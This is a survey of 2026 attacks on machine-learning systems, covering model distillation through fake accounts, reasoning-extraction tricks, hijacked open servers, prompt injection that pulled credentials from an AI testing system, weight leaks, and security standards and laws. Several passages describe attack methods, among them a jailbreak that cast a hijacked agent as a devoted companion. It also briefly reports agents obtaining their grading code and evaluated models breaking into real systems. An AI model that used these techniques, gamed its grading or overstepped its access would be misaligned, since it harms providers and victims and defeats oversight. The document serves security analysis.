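A scan can find an open server or a leaked key, but it can't show whether anyone has misused it. Researchers rely on incident reports for that, and most of the detailed ones date from 2026. The attackers in these reports used four kinds of access. Intended access is what a provider offers its customers, including any who sign up under a false name. Misconfigured access comes from an operator's mistake, such as a server without a login. Stolen access uses someone else's key or password. Leaked access comes from someone who passed on something they were allowed to have.

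### Copying a model through its answers

The largest known incidents, by number of queries, are attempts to copy language models through their outputs. They use distillation, in which a developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling somebody else's model without permission is a form of model extraction.

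Three American developers complained about model extraction within two weeks in February 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to the Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the memo, OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences. On the same day, Google (2026) reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world. One group had sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts meant to elicit its reasoning. According to TechInformed, Google describes extraction as an attack through legitimate access. The attackers used the model as any customer could, but Google forbids distilling Gemini without permission.

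The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

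Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, then send their customers' requests through those accounts. Some proxies also used API keys stolen from paying customers. The attackers therefore used the ordinary interface but gained access to it by fraud or theft.

### Why one account shows so little

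Anthropic's longer September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives the number of accounts for some of them. The table combines these numbers with the figures from the June letter, and its last two columns are calculated from the other columns.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
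|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 45 days | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send 26 requests a day. A limit of 100 queries a day would delay some of the attacks on image classifiers by months or years, but it would not have affected the average Alibaba account.

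These averages assume that every account lasted the whole campaign. Anthropic banned many, so the accounts must have been busier than this while they were active. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 each. With a limit of 100 a day per account, the same traffic would have needed about 30,000 accounts. Such a limit makes copying more expensive, but it caps the total only if accounts are hard to get. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

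Individual prompts didn't reveal the campaigns either. Anthropic gives an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which is a normal request. The request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts. Anthropic connected the accounts using evidence such as shared payment methods, matching traffic patterns and internet addresses. The proxies made this harder by mixing in requests from unrelated customers.

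Even a provider that links all its own accounts may see only part of a campaign. In a joint warning issued in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), say the companies spread their requests over several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single one would notice. The agencies recommend that these businesses compare their records. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers.

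### Getting more than the interface offers

Many of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the steps the model writes out before it answers. This text is valuable for training because a student model can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic tries to keep the full text from customers, so the API instead returns a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's system uses to retrieve the reasoning later in the conversation.

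According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. One lab sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

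Customers can therefore read at least what a provider documents, and sometimes more. For example, some services returned only five probabilities per token, but customers could use token biases to recover all the others. Anthropic has since made Claude summarise its reasoning and stopped letting new API accounts change the earlier messages that the reasoning depends on.

Some companies got Claude's outputs without querying it themselves. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps and routing services. A query limit on the buyer can't prevent this. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company to collect conversations. Anthropic's evidence is that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. This is suggestive but doesn't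 prove what MiniMax did with the conversations.

The campaigns also exposed other people's inputs. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. One engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, sent live passwords belonging to several large companies. DeepSeek forwarded working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic, an American company, could therefore read confidential inputs that their owners never meant to send it. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies.

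### How well the accusations stand up

The public replies so far don't settle much. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published an article about the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. Distillation is common, as Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't address the claim about thousands of fake accounts.

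The accusers have their own interests because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also cites the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's account as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero.

The agencies' warning gives Anthropic some support, since five of the six companies it lists are among Anthropic's seven. However, the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American developers. The warning also contains at least one error, in either its dates or its list of copied models. The agencies say DeepSeek copied these models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

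By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of these came after 5 June, or more than 2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it isn't always clear whose exchanges they were.

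The harm from the copying is even harder to measure. Anthropic says the transcripts helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, but nobody outside Alibaba can compare those models with versions trained without Claude's answers. Anthropic also says its own experiments found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and warns that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

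### Open servers as free computing power

People who hijack exposed servers usually want to use the model rather than copy it. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, attackers who mistook it for a real model sent it their complete instructions.

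These instructions were for an AI agent that would search the internet for targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, using about 74 tools. To stop the model from refusing, the attackers told it that reading secret keys was ordinary development work and gave it the role of a devoted companion for whom any refusal would be a betrayal. A day later, a request from another address asked the decoy to decode a command, which was a script for installing mining software.

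The attackers wanted access to the inputs and outputs of a misconfigured server. The owner of a real server would have paid for the computing power, and the websites under attack would have suffered most of the damage. Because the attackers had no account with a model provider, no provider could have banned them. None of the six attacks in the research literature covers this case, because the attackers didn't want to fool the model, copy it or learn about its training data. Anyone who considered only those six attacks would rate an open server running a free public model as almost harmless.

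The decoy recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files, and some may have come from researchers counting exposed servers. The count is evidence that strangers will find an open server, but it doesn't measure how often they take one over. Symantec's decoy never ran the agent, so the instructions show what the agent's operators wanted to do, not what they have done elsewhere.

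### Gateways and stolen keys

Companies that use several commercial models often send all their requests through a gateway, a program that passes each one to the right provider. The gateway holds the keys for every provider, so someone who breaks into it can use all the models. Gund and Maniath (2026), writing for Microsoft in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe such attacks. Intruders exploited the popular gateway LiteLLM, collected credentials, set up ways to get back in, and mined cryptocurrency.

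Anthropic reports that other attackers used prompt injection to extract keys from LiteLLM systems. At the start, these attackers needed only the ability to supply text that a model would read. One Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system returned the credentials it held, including working keys for paid access to several providers' models. The attacker then switched to the victim's keys and used similar methods against about thirty other AI companies in four days.

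Other thieves look for keys that developers have left in public. One member of ShinyHunters, a criminal network known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Members of the network also took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

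Attackers can also use stolen keys to hide. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, switching between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. In another scheme, criminals advertised cheap access to Claude, gave customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials through software the customers had to install.

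Anthropic says that in all these cases the attackers took the keys from its customers and never got into its own systems. Its figures don't measure how many keys thieves hold, because it can detect a stolen key only if the thief uses it or the owner complains.

### Parameters that got out

The best-known leak of parameters involved LLaMA, a family of Meta language models with up to 65 billion parameters. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta could turn down further applicants, but it couldn't get the copies back. It released the next version, Llama 2, for public download that July. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

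Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in. Anyone approved for a gated download can pass the file on, so one careless or disloyal person can leak it. When attackers can reach only a model's outputs, the provider can at least block further queries.

The distillation campaigns of 2026 copied models' answers but not their weights. Anthropic describes one deliberate attempt to use a restricted model. The criminal who attacked the thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen routes through vendors to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but none worked. Anthropic also says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricting access may have protected these models, although Anthropic could have missed some attempts.

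The theft of a model's weights may never become public. The thief copies a file and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. An owner who does notice may keep quiet for commercial reasons unless the law requires a report. A lack of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that a company's weights are safe.

The model itself can also gain access. OpenAI reported that agents it was testing in July 2026 had obtained private code used to grade them.

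### From reported cases to a rate

Incident reports cover only what somebody detected and then chose to disclose. If $N$ incidents take place, a share $d$ of them is detected, and the victims disclose a share $p$ of those, the number of public cases is

$$R=N\cdot d\cdot p$$

Suppose there are ten public cases. If victims detect 50% of all incidents and disclose 20% of those, there were 100 incidents. If they detect 5% and disclose 10% of those, there were 2,000. Nobody knows the detection or disclosure rate for attacks on machine-learning systems, so the ten cases are consistent with either total.

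Anthropic's February report covers 16 million exchanges, and the totals in its September report add up to about 190 million. Copying may have grown that much, but Anthropic also improved its detection during those months, so the increase is hard to interpret. The reports also don't give the total number of exchanges with Claude, so readers can't calculate what share came from copiers.

Detection also varies with the attack. Copying a model through an API leaves millions of entries in the provider's logs, and a large provider employs people to study them. The owner of a small server may notice only that it has become slow. Disclosure is selective too, and Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel, not typical ones.

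The nationality of the companies accused of distillation may partly reflect how providers look for them. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies in February, but Google's announcement refers to companies "all over the world". Because Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, a Chinese lab has to use false accounts even for ordinary work, and Anthropic searches for such accounts. An American or European rival could sign up under its own name, break the same rule against distillation, and look like any other large customer.

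### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In the 2023 paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that attackers in practice use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated mathematical ones. Smith and Ingram rely on this paper when they call ordinary break-ins more practical.

Smith and Ingram give examples from before 2025. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The files used a format that can run hidden commands when someone opens them. In late 2022, an attacker published a fake software package with the same name as one that the machine-learning library PyTorch depended on. The standard installer chose the fake package for some users, and the package sent password files and other private data to the attacker. These attacks didn't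 require knowing how the victims' models worked.

The incidents of 2026 mostly fit this argument. The attackers opened fake accounts, searched for keys, connected to servers that required no login and wrote persuasive prompts. The companies accused of distillation computed gradients, but for their own student models on their own hardware. They couldn't have computed Claude's gradients because they didn't have its parameters.

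Attackers who use simple access can still be skilled, and academic work can still be relevant to them. The lab that compared 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning ran the kind of systematic search that researchers use when they have only black-box access. The criminal who got keys out of an AI company's testing system used indirect prompt injection, which researchers had described years earlier. Model extraction was also an academic topic long before 2026.

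Academic papers underestimated attackers' query budgets. When Grosse and colleagues compared extraction papers with the number of queries practitioners allowed, attacks that needed more than 100,000 queries looked unrealistic. Alibaba's reported total is about 1,500 times that number. The comparison still makes sense for a company whose model serves a few known clients, but not for a commercial service that accepts anyone with an email address and a payment card, because an attacker there can multiply the limit by opening more accounts.

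The incident reports from 2025 and 2026 are much weaker evidence about evasion, the main use of gradients in the research. Nearly all the detailed reports come from companies that sell access to language models and keep the weights secret, so outsiders can't compute exact gradients. Banks and makers of face-recognition software publish far less, though people have more reason to fool their models. Many models inside phone apps have readable parameters. If a bank's liveness check is one of them, a fraudster could compute its gradients without querying the bank. A successful attack would then appear in the bank's records as a new customer passing the check.

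## What developers, standards and laws say about who may reach a model

Developers' policies, standards and laws describe intended access to a model, which may differ from the access that incident reports show attackers got. For example, Anthropic didn't offer its Mythos Preview model to the public, but in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and got an API key that let them reach the model for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on a report by the company, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights.

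A provider's claim that anyone can use its model or download its weights is easy to check by trying. A claim that private weights are secure is much harder to test, because one tester's failure to steal them doesn't show that a better-equipped attacker would also fail. Such a claim means little unless it specifies what kind of attacker the weights are secure against.

### Five levels of protection for parameters

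The American research organisation RAND (2024) defines five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. The scale draws on published attacks and interviews with 32 experts. The table gives the largest operation that each level should withstand, using RAND's definitions of the attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
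|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | 1 | several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | criminal groups and company insiders | 10 | several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | leading state agencies, in their ordinary operations | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | the most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

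Insiders don't fit the figures in their row. A disgruntled senior researcher may have little money and no helpers but already has access to the building and the network. RAND puts insiders in SL3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal group. A company at SL2 has no specific defence against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

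RAND also lists measures for each level, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The SL2 measures are mostly ordinary good practice, while those for SL5 would change how a company works.

| | SL2 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | encrypted, on servers only | on a completely isolated network, except for copies in use by customers |
| Staff access | hardware security keys, with a log of sensitive actions | supervision for everyone, and no back-up way to recover a lost encryption key |
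| Suppliers | a review of their security | in-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |
| Testing | outside reviews and rewards for reporting flaws | an active search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |
| Independent layers of security | no set number | eight |

One measure, which starts at SL4, is to have the hardware limit the rate of outgoing data so that stealing the weights takes longer. Copying two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but 18 days at ten megabits per second, which would give the company a better chance of noticing. Text answers are tiny by comparison, so in principle the limit needn't affect customers much. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

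The levels rest on rough estimates of how often each class of attacker would succeed with each of 38 methods, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The lowest score means a chance of up to 20% against a company with only basic security, and RAND generally introduces a defence at the first level whose attackers score higher than that. But if five groups each had a 20% chance and acted independently, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

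$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%$$

"Success" here includes any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the chance of stealing them would be lower. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the overall risk.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and didn't intend its lists as a standard. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has since been trying to make SL5 a level that companies could adopt.

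### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic aim for

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists 12 developers with published policies on severe risks. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use RAND's levels in their policies and call for more security as models become more capable. The table simplifies the thresholds, which the two companies define differently.

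| What the model can do | Google DeepMind recommends | Anthropic plans for itself | Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons | "Security level 2+" | its existing ASL-3 protections or better | precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for rare experts in developing new weapons of this kind | no separate level | protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | roughly SL4 |
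| Automate AI research | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | security research and closer monitoring | roughly SL4 |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines level 2+ as SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development. Google DeepMind considers anything above level 2+ unnecessary for weapons risks, partly because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. This argument is weaker if whoever steals the model passes it on to others. When Meta's LLaMA leaked, one person's copy became available to everyone.

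Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows the goals of RAND's security levels but not their lists of measures. It lets the company accept lower security if other companies protect similar models no better, or if Google decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. An outsider therefore can't learn from the framework how well Google protects any particular model. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher standard but criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

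Anthropic's earlier, stricter plans committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if its rivals match them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the industry, but Anthropic says it can't promise to follow this recommendation alone.

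Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different security standards, despite their similar names. SL3 should stop a malicious senior researcher. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. ASL-3 also excludes state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company says that no leading developer can currently stop such attackers.

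The same commentary lists ten of Anthropic's controls, including requiring a second person to approve access to the weights and limiting outgoing data. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them and didn't reveal which six. Details of a weakness would help a thief, but without those details a reader can't judge how good the controls are. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to improve security broadly by July 2027, but doubts that isolated networks, a central part of SL5, are feasible in the next year or two.

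Neither company's policy gives a current RAND level for its models. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. The speaker added that nobody had said this publicly.

### Outside checks so far

No outsider has publicly confirmed either company's security level. In the closest thing to an outside check, Anthropic gave METR confidential material to review the company's argument for a different claim, that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the argument was inadequate. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several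 new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the trust had not done so.

The incident in that headline shows why internal assurances aren't enough. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rated Claude's answers could use it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so Anthropic didn't notice for 11 months. An auditor who had read only the policy would have concluded that the filters were on. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no sign of serious misuse.

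### Choosing to publish the weights

Developers also decide how much access to give. Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. It had first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

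Moonshot had to limit the model before publishing it, because a developer can't ban users or filter answers on other people's computers. Removing knowledge is also harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, although someone with the right material could try to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning. The test score doesn't measure how hard that would be.

Developers have more control over who uses a model, and how, if they keep its weights private. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has more filters and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Anthropic can maintain this difference only while nobody else has the weights. Alibaba also kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private when it launched the model in November, as Bloomberg reports in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba can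 therefore still limit queries, close accounts and charge for every answer.

Publishing a model can also affect how other developers protect theirs. Under Google DeepMind's framework, strong protection does less good if an equally capable model is already available with weaker protection, so Moonshot's release could justify lower security for a Google model. This makes sense for each model separately, because someone who steals a model gains little if they could download an equivalent one. But it also lets the least cautious developer lower the standard for everyone.

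### European rules

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) turns some of these protections into legal duties. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess loan applicants or screen candidates for jobs. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to

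- poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components,
- evasion, and
- "confidentiality attacks", a term that the article leaves undefined but that would naturally include membership inference and model extraction.

Article 15 sets no query limit and no standard for how strong an attacker the system must resist. The security measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Providers assess their own compliance for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring, so a declaration that a system meets Article 15 is weaker evidence than an independent test.

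These duties probably would not apply to the bank's fraud classifier. The Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for those used to detect financial fraud. Article 15 could therefore require a bank to protect its loan model from evasion but not its fraud model, which thieves have more reason to attack.

The duties don't apply yet either. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028.

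Large general-purpose models come under separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. Recommended measures for unreleased parameters include encryption, a register of every device that stores them, and strict limits on who can reach them. The developer must keep protecting the parameters until it publishes or securely deletes them.

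The code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. Someone else's release can therefore remove a reason to protect a model, as with Google DeepMind's exception. The European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, so it doesn't have to rely only on the developer's description.

### Three state laws in the United States

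California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised change or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but unauthorised access to the weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A company would not have to report a theft with no known victims on that ground, so reports under the law are unlikely to show how often weights are stolen.

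New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report critical incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These laws make it easier to compare a developer's promises with its later conduct, although a published framework is still the developer's own account.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. How much these audits can establish will depend on what the auditors can see.

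### How much an auditor needs to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only submit queries will miss too much. With the parameters, an auditor can compute gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, study the model's internal calculations, and fine-tune the model to check for abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests.

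The privacy experiments described earlier support their argument. Attackers who saw only a model's final outputs detected much less leakage than those who could see and influence every training step, so an auditor who saw only those outputs could easily have concluded that the model leaked very little. Even full access has limits, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can stay hidden from an inspector who has both the parameters and the training data.

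The main objection is that every additional person with access is a possible source of a leak. If 20 outside auditors each independently had a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Some of RAND's experts believed that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access, including its own staff, to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

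Auditors can create risks even without having a model's weights, because they often need to test the model with its safeguards off to find out what it could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation broke into real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup had given them internet access.

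As a compromise, a developer could let auditors run calculations on the weights through an interface that prevents them from copying the file. RAND recommends such interfaces for a company's own staff from SL3 upwards. But detailed results can reveal the parameters. Suppose the interface shows the numbers entering and leaving a layer that computes $z=Wh$, where $h$ has 2,048 entries. With 2,048 linearly independent examples of $h$ and the matching $z$, an auditor could solve for the whole matrix $W$. One long document might supply enough examples, because a language model produces a new $h$ for every token. The developer would have to restrict or monitor the results, which could also block the tests that an auditor most wants to run.

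Confidential computing could let an auditor's program use the weights without the auditor seeing them. The hardware keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts strongly supported it as a way to protect weights, but RAND judged in 2024 that it wasn't ready for everyday use. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security research. The experts rated confidential computing and the management of encryption keys for weights as very important, but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. Each area received about five ratings on average, so the result is only a rough guide. Anthropic is working on a mock-up of a secure research environment, one of two long-term security projects it began in 2026.

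A 2026 proposal, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describes three levels of access for evaluators. The lowest consists of queries and minimal information, and the highest includes the parameters and comprehensive documentation. Stating the level in an audit would help readers interpret the results, because finding no problems through queries alone is weaker evidence than finding none with full access. But defining these levels doesn't oblige a developer to offer more than the lowest. The EU code says that evaluators should have adequate access, including to gradients where appropriate, but it also tells developers to consider the security risks, which a developer can cite as a reason to refuse.

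Auditors can also work from confidential documents. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research this way, and the documents were enough for it to reject the company's reasoning. Sharing documents puts the weights at no extra risk, but the developer chooses which ones to share, and the auditor can't tell whether they match the running system. The public also has to rely on an auditor whom the developer selected. Anthropic's trust can now approve the company's choice of reviewers, which helps somewhat, but the trust is itself part of Anthropic's governance.
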